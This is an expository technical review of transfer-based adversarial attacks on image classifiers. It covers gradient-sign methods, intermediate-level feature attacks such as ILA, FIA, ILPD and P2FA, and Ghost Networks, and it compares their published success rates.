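# Feature-level perturbation in over-parameterised networks and the transfer of adversarial examples

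## Background: adversarial transfer, feature maps and over-parameterised networks

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed slightly, sometimes imperceptibly, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. An example computed on one neural network often fools others too, and transferability is the degree to which this happens. Several methods increase transferability by disturbing the first network's internal activations while the attacker computes the example. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying the High-level Features for better Adversarial Transferability*, attribute the gain to over-parameterisation. They argue that a network has more parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts) than it needs, so it still classifies correctly under the disturbance, and the attack ends up targeting features that other networks also use.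 These two claims need separate evidence, because a network's tolerance of disturbance could be unrelated to transfer.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues computed adversarial examples for one network and tested them on others with a different number of layers, different regularisation or different initial weights. The other networks misclassified a relatively large fraction of them, as did networks trained on a separate set of images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed the vulnerability to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks, and gave the same explanation for why adversarial examples transfer across architectures and training sets.

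### Surrogate, target and budget

In a transfer attack, the attacker has full access to one network, the surrogate model, and uses its gradients to make an adversarial example. The attacker then uses the example on a target model, without using that model's parameters or gradients. The surrogate setting is called "white-box" and the target setting "black-box". Some black-box attacks query the target and use its outputs, but transfer attacks don't need to. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) review more than a hundred transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and call the target the "victim model".

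An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. The review allows 300 steps of computation for targeted attacks and 10 for untargeted ones.

The perturbation budget ε caps the change to any single pixel value. Writing $x$ for the clean image and $x^{adv}$ for the adversarial one, the constraint is

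$$\|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where the norm on the left is the largest absolute change anywhere in the image. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, ε = 16 lets every pixel value move by about 6% of the range. Budgets differ between papers, and success rates obtained under different budgets do not compare directly, because a larger budget makes every attack stronger.

The attack success rate over $N$ adversarial examples is

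$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i^{adv}) \ne y_i\big),$$

where $f$ is the target model, $y_i$ the true label of image $i$, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For a targeted attack the condition becomes $f(x_i^{adv}) = y_i^*$, with $y_i^*$ the chosen wrong label. The formula counts mistakes that the target would have made on the clean image anyway. Experimenters therefore often restrict the test to images that every network in the study classifies correctly. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, did so with 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

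### Following the gradient

Nearly all the attacks discussed here build on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. Let $J(x, y)$ be the surrogate's loss, a number that grows as the surrogate's prediction for image $x$ moves away from the true label $y$; the standard choice is cross-entropy. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. FGSM takes one step:

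$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each pixel value, so every value moves by the full budget. If the loss were exactly linear in the image, no other change within the budget would raise it more.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single step with many small ones and recomputed the gradient each time. Their method, now usually called I-FGSM, starts from $x_0^{adv} = x$ and repeats

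$$x_{t+1}^{adv} = x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)\big),$$

where $t$ counts the steps and α is the step size. They clipped the pixel values back into the permitted range after each step. Many later papers set α = ε/*T* instead, with *T* the total number of steps, so that the steps cannot add up to more than ε. As *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out, clipping remains necessary in projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of I-FGSM, because PGD begins from a random perturbation and leaves the step size free.

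Dong and colleagues added memory. Their momentum iterative method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total $g_t$ of past gradients, with $g_0 = 0$:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv}, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1}^{adv} = x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Raw gradients vary a good deal in size from one step to the next, and dividing by this sum puts them on the same scale. The decay factor μ sets how much earlier gradients count. With μ = 0 the method is the same as I-FGSM, and with μ = 1, the value that gave the best transfer, $g_t$ is a plain sum of the normalised gradients so far. Dong and colleagues used ε = 16 and *T* = 10, so α = 1.6, and many later papers copied these settings. A targeted version computes the loss for the chosen label $y^*$ and subtracts the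 step to reduce that loss.

The following success rates, in per cent, come from their untargeted experiments with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. All four networks are standard image classifiers.

| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

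### Why an example overfits its surrogate

I-FGSM fools its surrogate every time but transfers worse than a single-step attack. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of I-FGSM steps from one to ten, success on the other networks gradually fell, which they describe as overfitting. Different networks learn similar but not identical decision boundaries (the surfaces where the predicted label changes) around an image, and each network makes errors in some small regions where the others do not. An attack that greedily increases the surrogate's loss is liable to end up in one of those regions.

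On this view, making an adversarial example resembles training a model. The surrogate corresponds to the training data, and transfer to other models corresponds to generalisation. The analogy suggested borrowing the usual remedies for overfitting, including momentum. Dong and colleagues found that successive MI-FGSM steps point in more similar directions than successive I-FGSM steps, which may help the example escape poor local maxima of the surrogate's loss. Steadier steps may also cancel out less and so change the image more overall, in which case some of momentum's advantage may come from using more of the perturbation budget.

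The size of that advantage also depends on the pair of networks. With ResNet-50 as surrogate and VGG-16 as target, Wang, Ge and colleagues report success rates of 54.6% for FGSM, 36.5% for I-FGSM and 57.9% for MI-FGSM. I-FGSM again transfers worst, but MI-FGSM beats single-step FGSM by only 3.3 percentage points.

Data augmentation is the other technique borrowed to improve transfer. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Diverse Inputs Method (DIM). At each step, with probability *p* (typically 0.5), DIM resizes the current image to a random size and pads it with zeros before computing the gradient. *Admix* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021) adds a small portion of an image from another category to the current image, keeps the original label, and averages the gradient over several such mixtures.

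Random resizing and momentum both improve transfer considerably. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, with ε = 15 and Inception-v3 as the surrogate, I-FGSM fooled Inception-v4 14.8% of the time. Random resizing raised this to 35.5%, momentum alone to 36.6%, and the two together to 63.9%. For the same pair of networks at ε = 16, Admix reached 82.6%. The most similar method, which averages gradients over scaled copies of the image without mixing anything in, reached 69.4%. Admix averaged fifteen gradients per step and the other method five, so the mixing may not account for all of the difference.

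In the Admix paper, Wang, He and colleagues first tried ordinary mixup, a training technique that blends two images on equal terms, along with their labels. The attack's success rate on the surrogate fell from 100% to 71.8%, while its success rate on Inception-v4 barely changed (43.6% to 44.2%). They suspect that the second image took up too much of the mixture and that its label pulled the gradient towards the wrong objective. Varying the input seems to help only if the result still fits the original label.

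### Feature maps, skip connections and dropout

The same kind of variety can also be introduced further inside the network. A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, and the stack of grids from a layer is its feature map. Since a filter covers only a small region at a time, the grids keep a spatial layout similar to the image's. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) illustrates this with feature maps from Inception-v3. Papers call the output of later layers "high-level features".

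Feature maps matter to an attacker because the gradient passes through them. If $z_l$ is the feature map at layer $l$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x J = \left(\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{z_l} J.$$

The factor on the right depends on $z_l$ and on how the later layers process it. Altering $z_l$ during the forward pass therefore changes the gradient that reaches the pixels, and with it the next step of I-FGSM or MI-FGSM. Setting some activations to zero also blocks the gradient through them.

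Residual networks, or ResNets, have a particular structure that some attacks exploit. They consist of residual blocks, each of which computes

$$z_{l+1} = z_l + F(z_l, W_l),$$

where $F$ is a small group of layers with weights $W_l$. The term $z_l$ standing alone is the skip connection: it carries the block's input forward unchanged, so that $F$ only has to supply a correction. The gradient can return along the same route without passing through $F$, which makes very deep networks possible to train.

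Many networks already use dropout as a source of randomness in training. Dropout multiplies a feature map element by element with a random mask $r$ whose entries are 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. This keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one activation, which reduces overfitting. After training, users normally switch the mask off and multiply the activations by $p$ to keep their expected size the same as in training.

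### Spare parameters

An over-parameterised network has more parameters than its task requires. The evidence that trained networks are over-parameterised is mostly practical. Pruning deletes weights, usually those closest to zero. Engineers use it to shrink trained networks because many weights can be removed before accuracy falls much. Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it less precisely, so that with *k* bits each weight can take at most $2^k$ values. Wang, Zhang and colleagues cite the use of quantised networks on phones and embedded devices as a sign of redundancy, because the lower precision does not significantly change the results. They add that applying low precision uniformly does reduce accuracy, and that better schemes vary the precision according to each layer's sensitivity.

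Pruning and quantisation alter weights, whereas most of the attacks discussed here alter activations, and a network that tolerates the first may not tolerate the second. Deleting a weight changes the network in the same way for every image, while a random mask on a feature map changes different activations each time. There is some evidence that networks tolerate changes to activations too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues masked random activations in the late layers of the deep residual network ResNet-101 and found that light masking barely reduced its accuracy. Xie and colleagues also mention a defence from Dhillon and colleagues that prunes a random subset of activations, which would be of little use if the network could not classify without them.

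### Three meanings of "feature-level attack"

The literature applies the phrase to three different procedures. They share an interest in feature maps and not much else.

Some attacks run the surrogate exactly as trained but change the loss whose gradient they follow. They maximise a feature loss, which is wholly or partly the distance between the feature maps of the adversarial image and those of the clean one. Transferable Adversarial Perturbations (TAP) and the Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) work this way. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* warns that plain Euclidean distance is inaccurate when the content of an image shifts or rotates, because the feature map shifts with it.

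From here on, feature-level perturbation means that the attacker randomly changes the surrogate's feature maps at each step, then computes the ordinary classification loss and its gradient through the changed network. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) use the term in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* for random dropout and random rescaling of skip connections. The definition also covers Diversifying the High-level Features (DHF), the attack by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, and the Feature Augmentation Attack, which injects random noise into intermediate feature maps.

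The Pixel2Feature Attack uses feature inversion. The attacker perturbs the feature map, concentrating on the features that matter most for the classification, and then searches for pixel values that reproduce the perturbed features.

Published taxonomies group these methods differently. Wang, Ge and colleagues place ghost networks under ensemble attacks, DHF under model-related attacks, and Clean Feature Mixup, which randomly mixes other images' feature maps into the surrogate's, under new objective functions. All three methods produce a changed image within the budget ε. The target model receives only that image's pixels, so the attacker's changes to the surrogate's features are not applied to the target.

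When authors write that a perturbation does not hurt clean accuracy, they mean the surrogate's accuracy on unattacked images while its features or weights are perturbed. Nobody alters the target model, so its clean accuracy stays the same. The surrogate's accuracy matters because a network that no longer recognises the image provides little information about which pixels affect the label. Li and colleagues therefore want each perturbed copy of a surrogate to have low test error and to differ from the other copies. These aims conflict, since a stronger perturbation increases both variety and error. Clean accuracy is also an indirect check. After the first step, the attacker takes gradients at images that are already partly adversarial, and a perturbed surrogate that does well on clean images may behave differently on those.

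## Intermediate-level attacks: pushing feature maps away from their clean values

The usual reason for pushing a surrogate's feature maps away from their clean values is that different networks may compute much the same features in their earlier layers, so a change that disrupts those features on the surrogate should disrupt them on the target too. But the distance a feature map moves is, by itself, a poor guide to the effect on the output. A feature map in the middle of a ResNet-50 holds several hundred thousand numbers, while the network's ImageNet output has only 1,000 scores, so to a first approximation most of the directions in which the feature map can move have no effect on the surrogate's output. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the direction.

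### TAP: more change at every layer

Transferable Adversarial Perturbations (TAP), which Zhou and colleagues published in 2018, hardly chooses at all. It adds two terms to the classification loss and maximises the sum, which in outline is

$$J(x^{adv}, y) + \lambda \sum_l d\big(z_l(x^{adv}),\, z_l(x)\big) + \eta \, S(x^{adv} - x).$$

Here $z_l(x)$ is the surrogate's feature map at layer $l$ for image $x$, $d$ is a distance, and λ and η set the weight of each term. The first added term rewards any difference between the adversarial and clean feature maps, at all layers. Wang, Ge and colleagues describe the second as convolving the perturbation with a fixed kernel and rewarding a large result. If the kernel averages over a small window, neighbouring pixel changes of opposite sign cancel out, so the attack tends to produce broad smooth patches rather than speckle.

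### ILA: one layer and one direction

Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, restricted the search to a single layer and guided it by the direction in which an ordinary attack moves that layer's features. They reasoned that this direction is a useful rough guide because an ordinary attack, even when it transfers imperfectly, transfers far better than random noise. They also observed that larger perturbations are more visible in the image, but larger changes in a feature map need not be, so a feature change can grow considerably while every pixel stays within ε.

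The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) has two stages. First, an ordinary attack such as I-FGSM produces a guide image $x^{g}$, and with it a guide direction at the chosen layer, $v = z_l(x^{g}) - z_l(x)$. The second stage starts again from the clean image and takes signed gradient steps, clipped to the budget, that minimise the projection loss

$$L = -\, v \cdot \big(z_l(x^{adv}) - z_l(x)\big).$$

The dot product equals the component of the feature change along $v$ times the length of $v$, which is constant. Minimising $L$ therefore increases that component. The loss does not penalise movement perpendicular to $v$, so a feature change at 60 degrees to $v$ scores the same as one half as long that points along $v$.

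Huang and colleagues also tried a "flexible" loss that scores length and direction separately, with a parameter to balance them. It lowered the target models' accuracy by about one more percentage point, and the best balance differed between models.

They tested the projection loss on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with ε = 0.015 (about 4 on the 0–255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1). They measured the target's accuracy after the attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, twenty steps of I-FGSM left SENet-18 with 44.4% accuracy, DenseNet-121 with 45.8% and GoogLeNet with 58.6%. Ten steps of I-FGSM followed by ten of ILA left them with 27.5%, 27.7% and 35.8%. Both attacks used twenty steps, so extra computation does not explain the gain. ILA was slightly weaker on the surrogate itself, leaving it with 7.6% accuracy compared with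 3.3% under I-FGSM alone.

On its own, MI-FGSM transfers better than plain I-FGSM, but using it to supply the guide made the intermediate-level attack slightly weaker. SENet-18 kept 30.6% accuracy, a little more than when I-FGSM supplied the guide.

#### Choosing the layer

ILA's success depends on the layer it is aimed at, and an attacker who cannot test on the target model has to choose that layer using only the surrogate. Huang and colleagues ran ILA once for each candidate layer and measured the ratio of the resulting feature change to the guide's throughout the network. For some of the candidate layers, this ratio had a clear peak. The last of these layers was the best or nearly the best choice for transfer. In ResNet-18, it was the third of the four groups of residual blocks.

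Their explanation involves two opposing effects. They defined the best transfer direction as the perturbation that fools the most networks out of a large set, and estimated it with a perturbation that fools all four of their test networks. The angle between the I-FGSM guide and this direction is smaller at deeper layers, which favours late layers. When they used the four-network perturbation as the guide instead, ILA improved a great deal at early layers and little at late ones, as the explanation predicts.

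Near the output, however, the surrogate becomes almost linear. ILA in effect replaces the decision boundary with a flat surface perpendicular to the guide. In the last layers, this surface approximates the surrogate's boundary well but, they argue, is a poor match for the boundary that many networks share. To test this, they added three linear layers to the end of ResNet-18, with and without non-linear activations between them. ILA's performance at late layers fell more slowly in the version with activations.

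#### Comparison with TAP, and better guides

Huang and colleagues also compared ILA with TAP on 5,000 ImageNet images, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ε = 0.06. TAP reduced accuracy to 21.5% on Inception-v4 and 26.0% on Inception-ResNet-v2, while ILA reduced it to 16.3% and 21.7%. ILA used a half-finished TAP example as its guide, so the two attacks were not independent. They also had to reimplement TAP without the original code, and they report ILA at the layer that worked best on the targets, which a real attacker would not know. Still, the result shows that aiming at one layer in one direction can improve an example already made by enlarging feature differences everywhere.

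If the guide is only approximate, a better one should help. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, used information from every step of the first stage instead of only its final result. At each step $t$ they recorded the feature change $z_l(x_t^{adv}) - z_l(x)$ and the surrogate's loss. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the loss from the feature change, and used its coefficient vector $w$ in place of $v$. If only the last step enters the regression, the method reduces to ILA.

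As the regression's smoothing parameter goes to infinity, $w$ approaches the direction of the sum of the recorded feature changes, each weighted by its loss. On CIFAR-100, this simplified version reached an average success rate of 79.38%, compared with 79.55% for the best parameter setting. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from combining the directions, and very little from the regression itself.

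The same experiments showed that ILA works best with an early guide. Its success peaked when I-FGSM had run for about ten steps and declined with longer runs, even though plain I-FGSM transferred better the longer it ran. (On ImageNet, Dong and colleagues had found that plain I-FGSM transferred worse with longer runs.) Li, Guo and Chen infer that later guides fit the surrogate too closely.

### FIA: weighting features by importance

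The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) obtains its direction without running an attack first. It covers random parts of the clean image, passes the altered copy through the surrogate, and computes the gradient of the true label's score with respect to the feature map. It repeats this for $N$ different random masks $M_n$ and averages the gradients:

$$w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla_{z_l}\, s_y(x \odot M_n), \qquad \min_{x^{adv}} \; w \cdot z_l(x^{adv}),$$

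where $s_y$ is the score of the true label and ⊙ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel. A positive weight marks an activation that supports the correct label, and the attack suppresses it. A negative weight marks one that counts against the label, and the attack strengthens it.

A single gradient is noisy, and some of its large entries depend on the exact texture of a few pixels. Averaging gradients over many masks reduces this noise, because those entries change when a mask covers the pixels and tend to cancel. Activations that respond to the object keep a consistent weight whichever part of the image is masked. Another network that recognises the object probably relies on similar features, but there is no particular reason to expect it to share the first network's sensitivity to a few pixels.

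The argument is incomplete because masking changes the image but not the network. Averaging therefore filters out effects specific to particular pixels, but not necessarily those specific to the surrogate. A feature could matter on every masked copy and still have no counterpart in the target.

The choice of weights affects transfer. In experiments by Wang, Ge and colleagues, two variants transferred substantially better than FIA. One covers patches of several sizes instead of using FIA's masks, and the other keeps updating the weights with momentum. The Neuron Attribution-Based Attack (NAA) instead derives importance from an integral of gradients along a path, and the Blackbox Feature-driven Attack (BFA) computes its weights from the intermediate images of an I-FGSM run. BFA thus turns the information that Li, Guo and Chen had used into importance weights.

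### ILPD: one search instead of two

*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) criticises two-stage methods, including *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, which the same researchers, except Wangmeng Zuo, had written earlier. It objects that ILA's loss lets features move sideways from the guide direction. The guide direction raises the surrogate's loss, but adversarial directions are fragile, so a feature change that strays from the guide may be less harmful even if it is larger.

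The experiment used CIFAR-10 and two VGG-19 networks with identical early layers and different later ones. ILA changed the features in nearly the same direction as the guide (cosine similarity of about 0.90), but smaller changes that followed the guide exactly did more damage to both the surrogate and the target. Sharing the early layers isolates the effect of direction, but in a real attack the surrogate and target may not have these features in common.

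Simply extending the guide would not solve the problem, because there may be no image within the budget that produces the extended feature change. Intermediate-Level Perturbation Decay (ILPD) works in the other direction. Write the surrogate as $f(x) = g(h(x))$, where $h$ contains the layers up to the chosen one and $g$ the rest. ILPD maximises

$$\ell\Big(g\big(h(x) + \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\,[\,h(x^{adv}) - h(x)\,]\big),\; y\Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

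where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and γ > 1. With γ = 1 this is the ordinary attack.

Suppose γ = 10. The later layers then receive the clean feature map plus a tenth of the feature change, so the search has to find an image whose feature change causes misclassification even at a tenth of its size. When the attacker removes the decay, the finished image produces the full change, which is ten times as large and in the same direction. The reduced change has the same role as ILA's guide, but here the search finds both changes together. The full change is always achievable because it comes from an actual image within the budget.

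"Larger" here means larger than the shrunken version. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, ILPD changed the features less than ILA did, yet the target's loss was higher (4.54 against 4.08). This counts against the idea, shared by TAP and ILA, that bigger feature changes make examples transfer. Because the later layers are not linear, a change ten times as large does not produce ten times the loss. Even a high loss is hard to guarantee when γ is far above 10, and the main experiments keep γ between 2 and 10.

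#### What the decay does to the gradient

Let $\tilde z$ be the mixed feature map that the later layers receive. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the pixels is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\left(\frac{\partial h(x^{adv})}{\partial x^{adv}}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\tilde z}\, \ell\big(g(\tilde z), y\big).$$

I-FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so the factor 1/γ drops out. The decay then only moves the point at which the attack evaluates the gradient of the later layers from $h(x^{adv})$ to $\tilde z$, which lies closer to the clean feature map.

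Li and colleagues argue that evaluating the gradient at a less adversarial feature map makes it more like the target's gradient. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the output scores is $p - y$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ is 1 for the true label and 0 elsewhere. An ordinary attack fools the surrogate sooner and more thoroughly than the target, so their predicted probabilities differ more and more, and each step suits the surrogate better and the target worse. A less adversarial feature map keeps the surrogate's prediction closer to the one the target probably still makes.

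An experiment with ten pairs of VGG-19 networks tested how much such differences matter by replacing part of the surrogate's gradient computation with the target's. The replaced part was either the $p - y$ term or the pattern of active and inactive units in the later layers. Each replacement improved transfer markedly, though replacing $p - y$ helped more in the early steps and replacing the activation pattern helped slightly more at the end. ILPD, which uses nothing from the target, also brought the two networks' gradients closer, especially after the first twenty steps. After a hundred steps, its success rate was 4 percentage points above I-FGSM's.

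By the same analysis, ILA's guide $v$ is, to a first approximation, proportional to the gradient of the later layers at the clean feature map. ILA thus keeps this gradient fixed, while I-FGSM uses the gradient at the fully adversarial feature map and ILPD recomputes it at each step at a point between the two.

#### ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results

On ImageNet, Li and colleagues used 5,000 images and a ResNet-50 surrogate, which they split after its second group of residual blocks. They ran 100 steps with ε = 8. The thirteen targets included convolutional networks, four vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches) and a separately trained ResNet-50. The table gives success rates (%) for some of the attacks and targets. ViT-B and Swin-B are transformers, and ILA++ is a later version of Li, Guo and Chen's regression method.

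| Attack | ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B | Swin-B | Mean of 13 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 18.9 | 22.1 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 22.4 |
| MI-FGSM | 26.0 | 30.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 28.6 |
| DIM (random resizing) | 47.2 | 50.8 | 12.8 | 13.9 | 46.9 |
| NAA | 58.8 | 57.4 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 46.4 |
| ILA++ | 55.6 | 51.0 | 13.8 | 16.5 | 47.0 |
| ILPD | 69.9 | 64.7 | 20.4 | 26.9 | 57.1 |

Before ILPD, elaborate feature attacks did no better on average than randomly resizing the input. Adding resizing to ILPD raised its average on the twelve targets other than ResNet-50 from 54.8% to 63.2%.

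ILPD's lead is smaller on CIFAR-10, where the attacks used a VGG-19 surrogate with ε = 4 and were tested on seven target networks over the whole test set. ILPD averaged 62.8%, ILA++ 58.9% and I-FGSM 48.6%. On PyramidNet, the hardest target, ILPD beat ILA++ by only 0.6 points.

Some of the lead may come from tuning. The experimenters adjusted γ for each dataset, and the best values (10 for ImageNet, about 3.3 for CIFAR-10) come from tests on the same targets, while the competing attacks ran with their published settings. They also added Gaussian noise to the clean image at each step to match similar randomness in NAA and ILA++, but the simpler baselines had none. But every γ above 1 that they tried improved on the ordinary attack, and the choice of layer mattered little, whereas ILA needs a carefully chosen layer. Splitting the ResNet-50 at any of its first eleven positions gave an average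 above 53%, more than any competitor reached.

### P2FA: perturbing the features directly

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)* that earlier feature attacks, however many steps they take in pixel space, essentially take a single step in feature space along the direction of feature importance. This can happen with ILA and FIA because both objectives are linear in the feature map. Their gradient with respect to the features is a constant, $v$ or $w$, so every pixel step pushes the features in the same direction. The objection applies less plainly to ILPD, which recomputes its direction through the later layers at each step.

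P2FA shifts the feature map directly, several times and guided by feature importance, and then inverts the result to pixels. As with an extended ILA guide, there may be no image within the perturbation budget that has exactly the shifted features, so the inversion can only get as close as the budget allows.

Liu and colleagues report that P2FA transfers better than the best earlier attacks. Two groups have since tested it independently, both with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε = 16. Wang, Ge and colleagues measured success rates of 97.9% on VGG-16, 84.0% on Inception-v3 and 43.7% on the vision transformer ViT. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, obtained 98.2%, 83.1% and 39.4% on the same models. The second group was comparing P2FA with its own attack, but its results are so close to the first group's that it is unlikely to have implemented P2FA carelessly.

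Shaar and colleagues also ran ILPD and BFA on the same 1,000 images. They included the surrogate in their averages, but success on the surrogate does not measure transfer. Recomputed without it, the mean success rates (%) over the eight remaining undefended models are as follows.

| Surrogate | ILPD | BFA | P2FA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.5 | 82.2 | 81.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 76.2 | 87.9 | 89.4 |
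| VGG-16 | 76.7 | 76.2 | 63.5 |

The ranking depends on both the surrogate and the target. P2FA comes first with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, is roughly level with BFA with ResNet-50, and falls far behind the other two attacks with VGG-16. From ResNet-50, P2FA fooled ResNet-152 98.8% of the time but ViT-B/16 only 39.4% of the time, less often than BFA (49.5%) or ILPD (46.1%). Liu and colleagues base P2FA on critical features that different models share. On these figures, convolutional networks share far more of these features with one another than with a vision transformer.

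### Shared features without spare parameters

None of these attacks needs an over-parameterised surrogate. TAP and ILA run the network exactly as trained. FIA masks the image while it computes the weights, so its surrogate must tolerate missing pixels, but that is different from being over-parameterised. Only ILPD alters activations in the forward pass. On a clean image the feature change is zero, so the later layers receive the clean feature map, and the only disturbance that redundant parameters could compensate for is the Gaussian noise ILPD adds to the image.

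Huang and colleagues explain their results by the guide's angle and the linearity of the later layers, and Li and colleagues explain theirs by the alignment of gradients. Neither group invokes redundancy. Liu and colleagues argue that feature attacks transfer because of shared critical features. Wang, Zhang and colleagues make the same argument for DHF, which randomly mixes an image's own clean features back in. They also argue that spare parameters let the network tolerate the mixing, an argument that has no equivalent in the intermediate-level attack papers.

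Shaar and colleagues' experiments provide a rough check on whether larger surrogates improve transfer. All three attacks transferred better from ResNet-152 than from ResNet-50, which has fewer than half as many parameters. But VGG-16 has more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-152, and from it ILPD did about as well as from ResNet-152, BFA clearly worse, and P2FA worst of all. The networks also differ in architecture, and the set of targets changes slightly from row to row in the results, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of redundancy. It does show that a surrogate with more parameters does not always give better transfer.

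## Ghost Networks: random erosion of one trained model

In Ghost Networks, the attacker keeps the ordinary classification loss and changes the network, the reverse of the approach in TAP, ILA and FIA. Li, Bai and colleagues (not the Li and colleagues behind ILPD) circulated the method in 2018 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2020.

Ghost Networks builds on ensemble attacks. An example that fools several networks at once is more likely to fool another, so attackers often combine the gradients of several surrogates. The usual way to get accurate and varied surrogates is to train them separately, which takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues instead start from one trained network and randomly perturb its feature maps. Each random draw defines a slightly different network, which they call a ghost. The attacker creates ghosts by applying random numbers while computing a gradient,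 so they don't need to be trained or stored separately.

### Two kinds of erosion

Li and colleagues call the disturbance "erosion" and write its strength as Λ. For networks without skip connections they use dropout. Let $f_l$ be the function that turns the feature map $z_l$ into the next one, $z_{l+1}$. Dropout erosion replaces it with

$$z_{l+1} = f_l\!\left(\frac{r_l \odot z_l}{1-\Lambda}\right), \qquad r_l \sim \text{Bernoulli}(1-\Lambda),$$

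where each entry of the mask $r_l$ is 0 with probability Λ and 1 otherwise. The division by 1 − Λ keeps the average the same. An activation of size $a$ becomes 0 with probability Λ and $a/(1-\Lambda)$ the rest of the time, which averages to $a$. Without the rescaling, each block would receive a weaker input than the one it learned to process, and the shortfall would grow from block to block.

Network designers often put dropout only in a few late layers. Li and colleagues insert it in every block, so that the ghost networks differ in their simple early features as well as their high-level ones.

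For residual networks they disturb the skip connections, multiplying the input that each block carries forward by a random number before the block adds its correction $F$:

$$z_{l+1} = \lambda_l z_l + F(z_l, W_l), \qquad \lambda_l \sim U[1-\Lambda,\, 1+\Lambda],$$

where $U$ is the uniform distribution. There is one λ for each block, so it scales the whole feature map up or down together. Networks train best when the skip connection carries its input unchanged, and for this reason the attacker switches the random scaling on only after training.

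The effects accumulate, because one skip connection feeds the next. Applying the formula repeatedly from block $l$ up to block $L$ gives

$$z_L = \Big(\prod_{i=l}^{L-1}\lambda_i\Big) z_l + \sum_{i=l}^{L-1}\Big(\prod_{j=i+1}^{L-1}\lambda_j\Big) F(z_i, W_i).$$

In the trained network every λ is 1, so the last feature map is the first one plus all the corrections, equally weighted. Erosion changes these weights by multiplying each correction by the λ of every later block, so the contributions of early blocks vary most from ghost to ghost. The gradient has the same form, with the derivative of each $F$ in place of $F$.

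### A new ghost at each step

An ordinary ensemble attack on $N$ networks combines the outputs or losses of all $N$ at every step, so it needs $N$ times the computation of an attack on one network. Because ghosts need no extra training, an attacker could have hundreds of them, but running them all at each step would be impractical. Li and colleagues instead use a single ghost $M_t$ at step $t$ and a different one at the next step, a method they call a longitudinal ensemble. The update is the same as in MI-FGSM, except that the ghost's loss $J_{M_t}$ replaces $J$, and each step still takes one forward and one backward pass.

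With μ = 1, the value used in the experiments, the momentum term after ten steps is the sum of the normalised gradients of ten different ghosts, each taken at a different stage of the attack. Momentum therefore does some of the averaging that an ordinary ensemble does within each step. I-FGSM has no momentum term, so the ghosts' gradients combine only through the accumulated pixel changes.

An attacker can also mix the two schemes, for example by averaging ten new ghosts at each step. Over ten steps, this uses 100 ghosts and takes ten times the computation of using one ghost per step.

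### How much erosion the networks tolerate

To choose Λ, Li and colleagues measured accuracy on the whole ImageNet validation set at increasing strengths and stopped where it had dropped by about 10%. An attacker needs only the surrogate and some labelled images to follow this rule. The rule gave the following values.

| Network | Kind of erosion | Λ |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | dropout | 0.006 |
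| Inception-v4 | dropout | 0.012 |
| ResNet-50 | skip connection | 0.22 |
| ResNet-101 | skip connection | 0.16 |
| ResNet-152 | skip connection | 0.12 |
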